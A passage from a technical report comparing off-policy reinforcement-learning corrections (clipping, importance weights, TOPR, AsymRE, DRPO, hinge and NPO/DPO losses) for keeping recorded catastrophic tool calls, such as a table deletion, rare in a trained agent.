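| VESPO | 6e-17 | 6e-17 | 6e-17 | 6e-17 | 6e-17 |
| GIPO, σ = 1 | 1 | 9e-7 | 9e-7 | 9e-7 | 1 |
| Clipping without the ratio | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

#### Prefix ratios

A token's prefix ratio is the product of all ratios up to and including its own. Zhang et al. and Lei et al. both prove that this is the exact correction for that token's gradient. The token's ratio alone leaves out the chance that the current policy would have reached this point in the text. The product over the whole response is also unbiased, but the ratios of later tokens only add noise.

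The proofs assume a separate advantage for each token. With the critic's advantage of −0.001, token 11 would get a correct push of about −0.00001. With a single advantage of −10 for the whole response, it gets −0.126. The difference is bias, because the larger push penalizes token 11 for a deletion that the careless model completed but the current policy would almost certainly have abandoned. A trainer may welcome that bias for a catastrophic action, but both papers go on to change the ratio.

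Cumulative Token Policy Optimization (CTPO), from Zhang and colleagues, clips the prefix ratio to a range that widens with the square root of the token's position. The lower limit is 0.92 at token 11, so the decisive tokens and everything after them get zero gradient. Even at token 8,000, the length of the longest response in their experiments, the limit is 0.11, still far above the prefix ratio of 0.0126. The ten shared tokens at the start keep their full penalty.

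They trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code over up to five turns, which is closer to tool use than most experiments in this area. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 51.4% on four competition benchmarks with CTPO, 47.7% with GSPO and 43.2% with GRPO. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8%, 55.5% and 54.6%, respectively. Replacing the widening range with a fixed one lowered the larger model's CTPO result to 55.7%.

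Lei and colleagues found the exact prefix product too unstable to use. Their method, MinPRO, multiplies each token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the tokens before it. They reason that if the current policy would rarely generate the text so far, later tokens should have little influence. On the 30-token call, MinPRO cuts the misplaced penalty on tokens 14 to 30 by a factor of 79 and leaves token 11 with a push of −0.126. It doesn't help with the shared tokens at the start, whose weight stays at 1.

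In the main test, the training data was 32 to 47 updates old. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 59.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks with MinPRO, 56.8% with CISPO, 50.0% with GSPO and 46.4% with GRPO. With older data, the model averaged 58.3% with MinPRO and only 52.7% with the exact prefix product. On fresh data, MinPRO's lead over GSPO was only 0.1 percentage points.

#### Smooth weights

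*VESPO* multiplies the gradient of the whole sequence by W^c₁ × exp(c₂(1 − W)), where W is the product of the per-token ratios. For negative advantages, it sets c₁ to 3 and c₂ to 2. A response that has become half as likely (W = 0.5) gets a weight of 0.34 if its advantage is negative and 1.12 if it is positive. For the recorded drop, W is 2e-6 and the weight is about 6e-17, which is 34 billion times smaller than the correct importance weight, W.

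The paper applies this stronger suppression to bad responses to avoid over-penalizing those that already have low probability under the policy. In an ablation, the milder settings used for good responses made training unstable when applied to bad ones. With data from a policy up to eight mini-batches old, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 70.0% on four mathematics benchmarks with VESPO, against 59.1% for GSPO and 57.0% for GRPO. At a staleness of 64 mini-batches, VESPO reached 61.8%, while GRPO fell to 48.6%. On programming benchmarks, VESPO beat the next-best method by 1.2 points.

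The rankings differ between papers. In the VESPO paper's comparison, CISPO collapsed around step 280 and trailed VESPO by 21 points. In a test by Lei and colleagues on the 8-billion-parameter model, CISPO scored 56.6% and VESPO 55.1%. The two papers used different models, benchmarks and kinds of staleness, and in each the method the paper introduced came first.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GIPO*, call the loss of replayed examples to PPO's clipping "utilization collapse". Their method, Gaussian Importance sampling Policy Optimization, multiplies the ratio by a bell-shaped function of its logarithm, exp(−(log ρ)²/2σ²), where σ sets the width. The result is never exactly zero, but it can be very small. With σ = 1, the usual setting in their simulated robot-arm tasks, each decisive token gets a weight of about 9e-7. With σ = 0.5, which they used to train a 7-billion-parameter robot-control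 model, the weight is 3e-19. The bell-shaped factor can't exceed 1, so GIPO never gives a negative example more than its ordinary importance weight.

On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with stale data, GIPO's normalized score was 0.73, compared with 0.41 for SAPO, a smooth alternative, and 0.18 for PPO. The paper also tried a narrower σ for negative advantages, which suppresses unlikely failures more strongly. The score fell in all three comparisons, for example from 0.73 to 0.54. VESPO's result was the opposite, so extra suppression of negatives may suit language models on mathematics without being good practice in general, although the two functions also differ in other ways.

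#### No ratio, or only a filter

The last row of the table shows the variant from the Countdown experiments by Zhang, Kim and colleagues that keeps PPO's clipping but does not multiply the gradient by the ratio. With the careless model as the anchor, clipping still removes the three decisive tokens, so dropping the ratio alone does not restore them.

verl's pure rejection settings take the same idea further. They replace the ratio with a weight of 1 for data that passes a filter and 0 for data that fails. A negative example that passes gets its full penalty, and one that fails gets none, so the outcome for a recorded drop depends entirely on the statistic and limits in the previous table.

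### The mismatches these methods were built for

All of these methods correct for differences between near-identical policies. The typical case in the older verl guide is the same weights running at two numerical precisions. A token ratio of 1e-4 then probably means a numerical fault, so removing that sequence is sensible. Stale data produces larger differences, but even Lei and colleagues' most extreme test used data from at most 271 updates earlier.

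Lu and colleagues found that 95% of ratios were within a factor of about 4.3 of 1 in their stale setting and within a factor of 1.1 in their fresh setting. In the recorded drop, each decisive token is off by a factor of 79, and the whole call is off by a factor of 500,000. Within the range Lu and colleagues measured, an extreme ratio is a sign of unreliable data and suppressing it does improve accuracy, but an extreme ratio is normal for a recorded catastrophe.

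None of these experiments includes negative examples from another model or a red team. The accuracy figures are therefore good evidence for using these methods on a model's own data, but no evidence for applying the same filters to recorded catastrophes.

### Logged quantities that reveal dropped negatives

verl's standard health checks are unlikely to show that training has dropped the negatives. Suppose a third of a batch consists of 200-token transcripts that each contain the drop, the rest is fresh on-policy data of the same length, and the trainer uses sequence weights. The average weight is 0.67, and the effective sample size is 67%. The sample script in the 30 October guide warns only when these fall below 0.5 and 30%. Its other three checks cover the spread of the weights, the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence, and none of them would raise a warning either. The chi-squared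 check in particular responds to large ratios, not small ones.

Other quantities in the same logs are more useful:

- The minimum weight (`rollout_is_min`) would read 0.000002 with sequence weights and 0.0126 with token weights. It shows that at least one example has nearly vanished, but not how many.
- The fraction of low weights (`rollout_is_ratio_fraction_low`) counts weights below the reciprocal of the upper cap, which is 0.5 by default. With sequence weights it would read 33% in this batch.
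- The masked fractions (`rollout_rs_masked_fraction` for tokens and `rollout_rs_seq_masked_fraction` for sequences) show what the rejection filters removed. A filter on token ratios would remove only 0.5% of this batch's tokens, but a third of its sequences would have lost at least one.

These logs don't record which examples were negative. In a batch with one recorded drop among a thousand ordinary runs, the sequence figures would be 0.1%, which is easy to mistake for noise. Trainers need to compute these figures separately for the recorded negatives, where a value near 100% means the penalty is gone.

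Lu and colleagues propose measurements that also cover the gradient signal lost to clipping, which verl's correction logs miss. They count the samples whose gradient a method multiplies by exactly zero ("dead") or by a very small number ("suppressed"). They also multiply this factor by the advantage to estimate how much each sample contributes, and compute the share of the total contribution that comes from old data.

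The contribution estimate can mislead when applied to a whole recording. Under GRPO's clipping, the 27 shared tokens in the 30-token call contribute 10 each, or 270 in total, so the recorded drop would look like one of the strongest influences in the batch. The three decisive tokens contribute nothing, so a trainer has to measure them separately, and can find them by looking for the lowest ratios in each labelled negative. For this call, their combined contribution would be 0 under GRPO's clipping, about 0.4 under CISPO, 0.00006 under the exact sequence weight and 30 with no weight.

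## Unweighted negatives, minimum weights and tapered weights

The natural policy gradient keeps a strong push on a rare action, but it needs a critic that can value every possible command. Without one, a trainer can leave out the importance weight on each recorded drop, set a minimum for it, or let it shrink only once the action is rare enough.

### A push with no limit

Without an importance weight, one recorded drop contributes a gradient of −10 × (1 − π(drop)) to the drop logit, which approaches −10 as the drop becomes less likely under the policy.

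| Probability of drop | Surprisal | Push on the drop logit | Contribution to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −5 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | −9.9 | 46 |
| 1e-6 | 13.8 | −10.0 | 138 |
| 1e-8 | 18.4 | −10.0 | 184 |
| 1e-100 | 230 | −10.0 | 2,303 |

The last column is −10 × log π(drop), the amount that one recorded drop adds to the unweighted objective. Each tenfold reduction in the drop's probability adds another 23, without limit, but average reward can rise by at most 0.00001, however rare the drop becomes.

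*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* splits this objective into two sums. The sum over recorded successes reaches a maximum when the policy reproduces them, but the sum over recorded failures has no maximum, because training can always increase it by making any one failure less likely. On-policy REINFORCE uses the same formula safely because it rarely samples actions with tiny probabilities.

*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about reusing one recorded example many times. Each update on a positive example makes the action more likely and shrinks the example's next gradient, while each update on a negative example makes the action less likely and leaves its next gradient at least as large. The gradient is bounded when the policy chooses among separate actions or tokens, as the table shows. It has no bound for a robot controller with a bell-curve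 policy over continuous movements, where it grows with the distance between the recorded movement and the policy's average.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, using 16 solutions per problem sampled from the model before training. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Unweighted REINFORCE raised accuracy at first, but then the model collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs contained no answer that the checker could find.

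### Balancing negatives with positives

About two thirds of the GSM8K solutions were correct, so a majority of positive examples didn't prevent the collapse. Huo and colleagues derive when positive examples can hold a policy in place. Let r be the total of the negative advantages in the recordings, ignoring their sign, divided by the total of the positive ones. If r is below 1, an action's probability can settle at

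P + r/(1 − r) × (P − N)

where P is the share of the positive total that falls on the action and N is its share of the negative total.

Suppose renaming a table is right in some cases and wrong in others that look the same to the agent. Renaming receives 30% of the positive total and all of the negative total. Its probability settles at 22% if r is 0.1 and at 12.5% if r is 0.2, and it falls to zero if r is 0.3. For r between 0.3 and 1, the formula gives a negative probability, so the rename logit keeps falling without limit. At r = 1 there is no resting point unless the positive and negative totals are distributed across actions in the same way, and above 1 any resting point is unstable.

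A drop never appears among the positive examples, so P is 0 and N is 1. The formula then gives a negative probability for every r above zero. Adding correct examples can stabilize the other actions, but the penalty on drops still has no stopping point.

The same reasoning may explain the GSM8K collapse. The ratio applies to each problem separately, and a hard problem has mostly wrong solutions even if the data as a whole does not. Most wrong solutions also never occur among the correct ones.

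Methods that subtract the group's average reward set r to exactly 1, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. *ASymPO* (2026) adds that equal totals don't guarantee equal influence. Each response contributes its advantage times its average surprisal per token to the loss, so positive and negative responses can contribute very different amounts and make training unstable. In a group of seven archives and one drop, the advantages are +1.25 for each archive and −8.75 for the drop. The archives contribute almost nothing because the agent already archives nearly every time. The drop has an average surprisal of 13.8 per token, so it contributes 8.75 × 13.8, or about 121, and the gradients are similarly unequal.

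### Lowering the baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, change the balance through the baseline, the number that a trainer subtracts from each reward. Their method, AsymRE, uses no importance weight and maximizes the average over the recordings of

log π(a) × (R(a) − V)

where V is an adjustable baseline. The positive total minus the negative total equals the recordings' average reward minus V. Lowering V below the average reward therefore makes the positive examples dominate.

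For a policy with one logit per action and V below the average reward, training provably ends at a policy at least as good as the one that made the recordings, usually with several actions still in use. When V is at or above the average, the final policy typically keeps a single action, which may not be the best one. In a test with 100 actions, the policy kept many of them when V was below the average reward of 0.54 and only one when V was above it. Repeating the procedure 40 times with fresh recordings did not recover the lost actions.

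The language-model results match this threshold. Arnal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH, which contains competition-style school problems, with rewards of 1 and −1. The model that generated the solutions was up to 250 training steps old. All seven runs that used the group's average as the baseline collapsed, while all seven that lowered it by 0.1 stayed stable. Accuracy generally improved as the baseline approached the average from below. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model showed the same pattern.

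In an outside comparison, Lei and colleagues trained on stale data and found that AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. AsymRE scored nine points higher than GRPO on MATH500 but lower on all three competition benchmarks.

Lowering the baseline weakens the penalty on recorded drops and can eventually reverse it. The table uses the careless model's recordings, which have an average reward of −5 and half of which are drops.

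| Baseline V | Advantage of archive | Advantage of drop | Final probability of drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| −6 | +6 | −4 | 0 |
| −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| −12 | +12 | +2 | 14% |

At V = −6 the drop logit still falls without limit, because the advantage is negative and unweighted. The penalty disappears at V = −10, the reward for the drop. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that, in general, a baseline guarantees stability only when it is as low as the worst reward, and then the negative examples no longer act as negatives.

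Yao and colleagues show why the sign can flip. AsymRE equals ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that trains the model to imitate the recorded responses. Imitation is harmless when an older copy of the same agent made the recordings, but a careless model's recordings include drops, which the term also trains the model to imitate.

The danger is greatest when the red team always drops the table. Every recording in a group then earns −10, so the group's average is −10. Lowering the baseline to 0.1 below that average gives each drop an advantage of +0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, about 740 updates on such groups would raise the probability of a drop from 1e-6 to 50%. A trainer who uses AsymRE on these recordings needs to set the baseline separately or include safe actions in every group.

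### A KL term that supplies a resting point

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which off-policy updates leave the best policy unchanged once training reaches it. Among updates that combine a weight on the whole sequence, a baseline and an optional KL term, they prove that only two kinds can do so. One uses the full importance weight, which nearly silences the recorded drop. The other leaves the weight out and subtracts a KL term from each recorded reward:

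R(a) − β × log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

Here π_ref is a fixed reference policy and β sets the strength. The baseline is the group's average of these adjusted rewards.

Let the reference be a frozen copy of the agent before training, with a drop probability of 1e-6. As the drop becomes rarer than that, the logarithm becomes negative and the adjusted reward for a drop rises above −10. The push stops when it equals the adjusted reward for an archive, which is about zero. This happens at a probability of

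0.000001 × exp(−10/β)

The probability settles at 4.5e-11 when β is 1 and at 1e-8 when β is 2.17. With the careless model's recordings, it comes within about 10% of the 1e-8 target in about 35 updates.

The KL limits discussed earlier hardly restrained a rare action because they averaged over the old policy's behaviour, which almost never includes drops. Here the average is over the recordings, half of which are drops, so the term acts at full strength.

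This makes the method attractive for recorded catastrophes, but its usefulness depends on what the recordings contain. If a group contains only drops, its adjusted rewards are all equal, so every advantage is zero. The paper's guarantee for this update also requires data that covers the behaviour of every policy the model could learn, which red-team transcripts don't provide. A lowered baseline reduces this requirement to coverage of one good policy, because it makes training more cautious about actions that are rare in the recordings. That caution doesn't target drops, however, because they are common in a red team's recordings.

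### Limits from below and above

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes several methods with a single formula. An example's gradient is its importance ratio, clipped to a lower and an upper limit, times its reward times ∇log π. Positive and negative examples have separate limits. The table lists each method's limits and the resulting push from a recorded drop with a ratio of 0.000002.

| Method | Limits for positives | Limits for negatives | Push from one recorded drop |
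|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on successes | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| Unweighted REINFORCE | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | −10 |
| Full importance weights | 0 to infinity | 0 to infinity | −0.00002 |
| Truncated importance weights | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.00002 |
| TOPR | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.00002 |
| TOPR with a floor | 1 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 | −0.1 |

TOPR, the paper's own method, gives good examples full weight even when the model assigns them low probability, and reduces the penalty on bad examples as the model becomes less likely to produce them. The variant in the last row sets a minimum weight on negatives, which looks like a simple way to keep the recorded drop useful. GPPO's retained gradient, described earlier, amounts to a minimum weight of 0.8.

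The paper proves that any such floor makes the objective unbounded. For a negative example with ratio x and lower limit a, the argument runs as follows:

1. A gradient with weight x comes from an objective of x times the reward. Below the floor the weight is the constant a, and the matching objective is a × (1 + log(x/a)) times the reward.
2. If a is zero, only the first form applies near x = 0. The ratio can't be negative and the reward is, so a negative example never contributes more than zero. Positive examples also have a maximum, because no probability exceeds 1.
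3. If a is above zero, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as x approaches zero. Multiplying it by a negative reward gives a contribution that grows without limit.

A floor of 0.01 therefore makes the push 100 times slower but doesn't stop it. With the careless model's recordings, each tenfold reduction in the probability of a drop takes about 230 updates, compared with 2.3 without a weight. Going from 1e-6 to 1e-8 takes about 460 updates, and 100,000 updates would lower the probability by more than 400 orders of magnitude.

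Cao and colleagues' result leads to the same conclusion in a different way. The best policy never drops the table, so the correct weight on a drop under that policy is zero, but a minimum weight keeps it above zero.

The proof covers the objective, but the damage to a real network depends on how long training continues. The paper's experiments test only the full weight of unweighted REINFORCE, not a small minimum weight. A minimum weight of 0.01 over a few hundred updates could be harmless. A trainer could also remove the recorded drop from the data once its probability reaches the target. That example would then stop lowering the probability, though later training could raise it again without anyone noticing.

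### TOPR on mathematics problems

The GSM8K comparison also included PPO, DPO and TOPR, all trained on the same fixed set of solutions as unweighted REINFORCE. PPO stalled because the importance ratios of most examples soon moved outside its range of 0.8 to 1.2, and those examples stopped contributing gradients. DPO improved the model more than PPO but stayed well below TOPR, which kept improving throughout. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the untrained model's accuracy.

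Negative examples accounted for a substantial part of the gain. Removing them from the GSM8K data left training stable but made accuracy much lower. Using negatives mainly reduced the number of problems that the model almost never solved.

The upper limit on the weight mattered less under ordinary settings. Full importance weights performed as well as TOPR when a third of the solutions were wrong and the size of each gradient was limited to 1. When the share of wrong solutions was raised to 60% and the gradient limit to 100, training with full weights increased the share of bad outputs from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved the model. Negative examples with very large ratios caused this failure, which is the opposite of the problem with the recorded drop.

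The paper varied the effective share of positive examples, which is their share after the baseline reweights successes and failures. For example, a baseline of 0.8 gives a dataset that is half successes an effective share of 10%. On both GSM8K and MATH, accuracy peaked when the effective share was about 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%.

This seems to contradict AsymRE, which does best when positives outweigh negatives. The results probably differ because AsymRE gives negative examples a constant weight, while TOPR's weight shrinks as the model unlearns them. TOPR can start with many failures without them dominating later. The weight on positives also mattered. Truncated weights, which shrink for unlikely successes too, reached a slightly higher peak than TOPR but did much worse when successes were scarce.

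These results don't help much with the recorded drop. Their negative examples all came from the model as it was just before training, so each began with a ratio of 1 and a full penalty. The drop begins with a ratio of 0.000002 because a different model recorded it. Standard TOPR treats it like a failure that the model has already unlearned and, by design, gives it almost no penalty.

TOPR's full-weight positives don't make up for its down-weighted negatives. A recorded archive with a reward of 1 has a weight of 1, but it lowers the drop logit by only 0.000001 times the learning rate, because the agent already archives almost every time. The TOPR paper lists training on another model's data as future work and warns that it may cause numerical difficulties.

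### A taper that starts at a chosen probability

Huo and colleagues' method, Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization (DRPO), measures how far a recorded action is from the current policy by its surprisal, D. A negative example keeps its full weight up to a threshold τ. Beyond it, the weight is

exp( −λ × (D − τ) / c )

where λ and c set how quickly the weight declines. Positive examples keep a weight of 1 throughout. The software recalculates the surprisal under the current policy and treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the model can't lower its loss by manipulating the weight.

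TOPR's weight on negatives is the special case where the threshold is the action's surprisal under the behaviour policy and λ/c is 1. The careless model drops the table half the time, so the threshold is 0.7 and the weight starts to decline as soon as the agent drops the table less often than that. At a surprisal of 13.8, the weight is almost zero.

The threshold can instead express how rare the action needs to be. Suppose the operator can accept a probability of 1e-8, which is a surprisal of 18.4. The weight then becomes

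min( 1, (π(drop) / 0.00000001)^(λ/c) )

A recorded drop at 1e-6 keeps its full push of −10 and reaches the target in about five updates. With λ/c = 1, the weight is 0.1 at a probability of 1e-9 and 0.01 at 1e-10. The table shows how the probability changes from 1e-6 under four rules, using the careless model's recordings.

| Updates | No weight | Floor of 0.01 | Standard TOPR | Taper from 1e-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
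| 10 | 4.5e-11 | 9e-7 | 1e-6 | 1.3e-9 |
| 1,000 | 1e-440 | 4.5e-11 | 1e-6 | 1e-11 |
| 100,000 | 1e-43,435 | 1e-440 | 8e-7 | 1e-13 |

Huo and colleagues prove the general pattern for a policy with one logit per action. The probability of a repeatedly penalized action falls exponentially with the number of updates when there is no taper, but polynomially with a taper, in proportion to the number of updates raised to the power −c/λ. A steeper taper (a larger λ/c) slows the fall further. With λ/c = 2, the probability after 100,000 updates would be about 2e-11.

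With the taper, the recorded drops also regain their full weight if other training raises the drop's probability back above 1e-8, provided they are still in the data. PPO's clipping would not restore their weight if the careless model were the anchor.

The threshold rule doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities either. This is useful when a human tester or a script produced the recordings, because neither provides a probability for the denominator. But the trainer has to choose the threshold, and Huo and colleagues acknowledge that surprisal can't distinguish an obsolete negative example from one that is still useful. A harmless old formatting mistake and a database deletion can both have a surprisal of 13.8, so the trainer has to use judgement to give them different thresholds.

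### Experiments with near and far negatives

To test whether distant negatives cause the damage, Huo and colleagues built a simulated task with a bell-curve policy over continuous actions. Each situation had four good actions and eight bad ones. The bad actions all had the same advantage but lay at different distances from the current policy. The researchers then changed the weight on near or far negatives, with five standard deviations as the boundary, and ran each version with 20 random seeds:

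- Removing the near negatives left the collapse in performance largely unchanged.
- Removing the far negatives, or capping their gradients, eliminated the collapse and restored the reward.
- Scaling down all negatives equally also rescued training.
- Removing the far negatives and giving their total weight to the near ones helped only partly.

The results support the idea that oversized gradients from distant negatives cause collapse, but those gradients grow with distance because the task's actions are continuous. A recorded drop's push on its logit can't exceed 10, so a language model is at risk more from repeated updates than from any single large one. However, the paper's measurements on a language model show that gradients from wrong answers remain substantial at high surprisal.

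In a second test on the same task, a moderate amount of negative signal gave higher reward than training on positives alone, but larger amounts lowered reward. The designers had placed the best action on the opposite side of the good examples from one of the bad ones, so some benefit from pushing away from bad examples was built into the task.

The language-model experiment used Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier. Huo and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters for 1,200 steps on a fixed set of 6,000 puzzles. Each puzzle came with one correct solution and 9 to 16 wrong ones generated by a program. This setup is closer to training on recorded catastrophes than the other experiments on these methods are, because the negative examples didn't come from the model being trained.

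| Method | Solved by the most likely answer | Solved in at least one of eight attempts | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRPO | 7.62% | 15.72% | 99.40% |
| TOPR variant | 7.53% | 14.41% | 99.14% |
| AsymRE | 6.80% | 14.38% | 99.48% |
| DPO | 2.32% | 8.48% | 66.24% |

When trained on the correct solutions alone, the model solved 14.0% of the puzzles in at least one of eight attempts, so DRPO gained 1.7 percentage points from the negatives. The evidence for this gain is thin because the scores come from two random seeds and the best setting in a search, and the paper doesn't claim statistical significance.

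The comparison methods also differed from their originals. The program that wrote the wrong answers had no probabilities to record, so the TOPR variant estimated a behaviour policy during training. It raised the ratio to the power 0.25, which makes the weight decline more slowly than in standard TOPR. It performed poorly with a power of 0, which removes the weighting. AsymRE worked best with a baseline of −1. This equals the reward for a wrong answer, so the negative examples have no effect.

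DRPO ran with a threshold of 0, so any answer with a probability below 1 got less than full weight. The experiment therefore tested the taper but not the full-weight zone that would help a recorded drop. With the selected settings, λ = 1.897 and c = 2, a single action with a probability of 1e-6 would get a weight of 0.000002, the same as under TOPR.

Huo and colleagues also report results on nine simulated-robot datasets from the D4RL benchmark, again with a threshold of 0. DRPO's total score was 698.8, compared with 698.5 for the best of three published methods that they didn't rerun. They mark the comparison as pending a formal run and audit and leave the entries for Hopper, one of the three robots, open, so the scores are provisional.

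None of the papers on TOPR, AsymRE or DRPO tests an agent that calls tools. Their language-model experiments cover mathematics and arithmetic, where a wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and the papers measure success by average accuracy. These experiments show which weights keep a model stable, but they don't measure whether training made a rare, severe action rarer.

### Setting the threshold for a tool call

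An agent's tool call has many tokens, so a trainer has to choose which surprisal to compare with the threshold. In the Countdown experiment, DRPO used the average surprisal per token so that long answers wouldn't look more distant than short ones. In the 30-token call that deletes the table, the three decisive tokens have a combined surprisal of 13.8. If the other 27 tokens are nearly certain, the average is only 0.46. With a threshold of 18.4 on that average, the taper would start only once the probability of the whole call fell to about 10⁻²⁴⁰, which would almost never happen.

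Summing the surprisal of every token causes the opposite problem. In a 200-token transcript whose harmless tokens average 0.3 in surprisal, those tokens alone contribute 59. The total is far above 18.4, so with λ/c = 1 the weight is about 2e-24, even though the deletion itself is no rarer than before.

The threshold works as intended if the trainer adds up the surprisal of only the three decisive tokens. The recording then keeps its full weight until the tokens' combined probability falls to 1e-8, which happens when each has dropped from 1% to about 0.22%.

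The penalty should also apply only to those tokens, so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid the database tool. If the threshold used the surprisal of the whole call, the agent could meet the target mostly by avoiding the tool, and still be almost as likely to delete the table when it did use the tool.

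## Separate losses and replayed prefixes alongside on-policy training

A weight with a threshold can keep the penalty on a recorded drop strong until the action is rare enough. The trainer still has to fit that penalty into a run that is teaching the agent its ordinary work. One way is to leave the on-policy training unchanged and give the recordings a loss of their own:

total loss = on-policy loss + λ × average, over recorded negatives, of ℓ(p)

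Here p is the current policy's probability of the recorded drop, ℓ is a loss function for the negatives, and λ sets its strength. Training lowers the total. The on-policy part keeps its own samples, advantages and clipping. PPO's clipping and the ratio filters don't apply to the recordings, because ℓ doesn't need to contain an importance ratio.

λ controls how fast the drop's probability falls but not where it stops. The agent's own samples contain almost no drops, so the on-policy loss can't notice that the penalty has gone too far. It does protect what the agent does often. If the extra loss damages archiving, rewards fall and on-policy training can repair the damage. The stopping point for the drop has to come from ℓ.

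### One recorded drop in a GRPO group

Some methods mix recorded runs with the agent's own samples instead. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) describes LUFFY, which adds an expert's solutions directly to GRPO's groups of sampled runs. Adding a recorded failure in the same way has bad side effects.

If a group contains seven archives sampled from the agent, each with a reward of 0, and one recorded drop with a reward of −10, its average reward is −1.25 and its standard deviation is 3.31. The drop therefore gets a normalized advantage of −2.65, and each archive gets +0.38. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight for the standard deviation gives the −2.47 mentioned earlier.) As before, the size of the penalty makes no difference, so a −0.1 penalty for a formatting slip gives the same advantages. When the standard deviation divides by N, one member that scores below N −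 1 equal ones always gets an advantage of −√(N − 1).

The +0.38 advantage of the seven archives does not reflect their quality. Adding the same constant to the advantage of every on-policy sample has no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline has none. But in any single batch, it makes whatever those seven runs happened to contain slightly more likely, which adds noise.

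The side effects are worse when the agent's own runs differ in quality. Suppose four of the seven succeed and earn 1, while three fail and earn 0. Without the recording, the normalized advantages of a success and a failure differ by 2.02. With the recorded drop in the group, they differ by only 0.28, so the agent learns its ordinary task about seven times more slowly from that group. Raising the penalty to −10,000 shrinks the difference to 0.0003 and barely changes the push on the drop.

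One benefit of injection is that the seven archives, like the recorded archives described earlier, cancel the penalty on any opening tokens they all share with the drop. A separate loss lacks this cancellation, so it has to exclude the shared tokens in some other way.

### Candidate losses on the same recorded drop

The table compares how strongly one recorded drop pushes down the drop logit, before multiplying by λ and the learning rate. A λ of 10 would match the reward of −10. The second column of numbers shows the push that remains after the drop probability has fallen to 1e-8.

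| Loss for the recorded drop | Push at p = 1e-6 | Push at p = 1e-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p) | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Cross-entropy on archive | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Log-probability, log p | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge with a target of 1e-8 | 1 | 0 |
| NPO, starting policy as reference, β = 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| NPO, starting policy as reference, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| NPO, careless model as reference, β = 1 | 0.000004 | 0.00000004 |
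| NPO, careless model as reference, β = 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| DPO, starting policy as reference, β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| DPO, careless model as reference, β = 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| DPO, careless model as reference, β = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

#### Unlikelihood and cross-entropy

Unlikelihood training penalizes a bad token by minimizing −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the gradient with respect to the token's logit. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and the derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), so the gradient is p. The loss therefore has a small gradient when the bad token is rare.

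Cross-entropy training on the safe action minimizes −log π(archive). With only two actions, π(archive) equals 1 − p, so this is the same loss, −log(1 − p). This is why more demonstrations of correct behaviour hardly change the probability of an action the agent already avoids.

A larger λ doesn't solve the problem. A λ of one million would restore a push of 1 at the starting probability, but if the agent later drifted to dropping the table 1% of the time, each recorded drop would push with a strength of 10,000.

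*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei et al., 2026) modifies unlikelihood to avoid pushing too hard on very common tokens such as punctuation. It replaces the loss with 1/(2 − p), which stays bounded as p approaches 1. This also weakens the push on rare actions to about p/4, a quarter of the original.

Their method of weighting tokens is more useful here. They prompt a copy of the model to reason carelessly, and penalize a token only if the careless copy gives it a higher probability than an unprompted copy does, in proportion to the difference. In the 30-token tool call, comparing the careless model with a frozen copy of the agent would give a weight of 0.78 to each of the three decisive tokens and zero to the 27 tokens on which the models agree. This would keep the penalty off the database tool without anyone labelling tokens by hand. With real recordings from another model, small disagreements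 would leave small penalties on many harmless tokens.

Their gains of 2.3 to 7.5 percentage points on seven mathematics benchmarks came from tokens the models had sampled themselves. A term with a weight of 0.01 kept each model close to its starting point. The results support this way of selecting tokens, but they don't cover actions the model never samples.

#### Log-probability with and without a stopping point

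Minimizing log p is the unweighted negative again, with a push close to 1 for any rare action and no stopping point.

A hinge loss adds the limit. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) defines the usual version for classifiers, which becomes zero once an example is on the correct side of a margin. Applied to a recorded drop, the loss is

max(0, log p − log(target))

With a target of 1e-8, the push is about 1 until p reaches the target and zero afterwards. At λ = 1 and the earlier learning rate of 0.1, twenty-four recorded drops are enough to reach the target. As with a taper, the push returns if other training raises p again.

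The hinge is easier to reason about than DRPO's taper because it leaves no residual push that accumulates over a long run. But it does nothing while the probability is below the target, so training on other tasks can raise the probability back to the target before the hinge responds. A cautious trainer would therefore set the target below the rate that the operator can accept.

#### NPO and DPO depend on the reference policy

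Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, developed NPO for unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. They start from the DPO loss and delete the preferred response, which leaves

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

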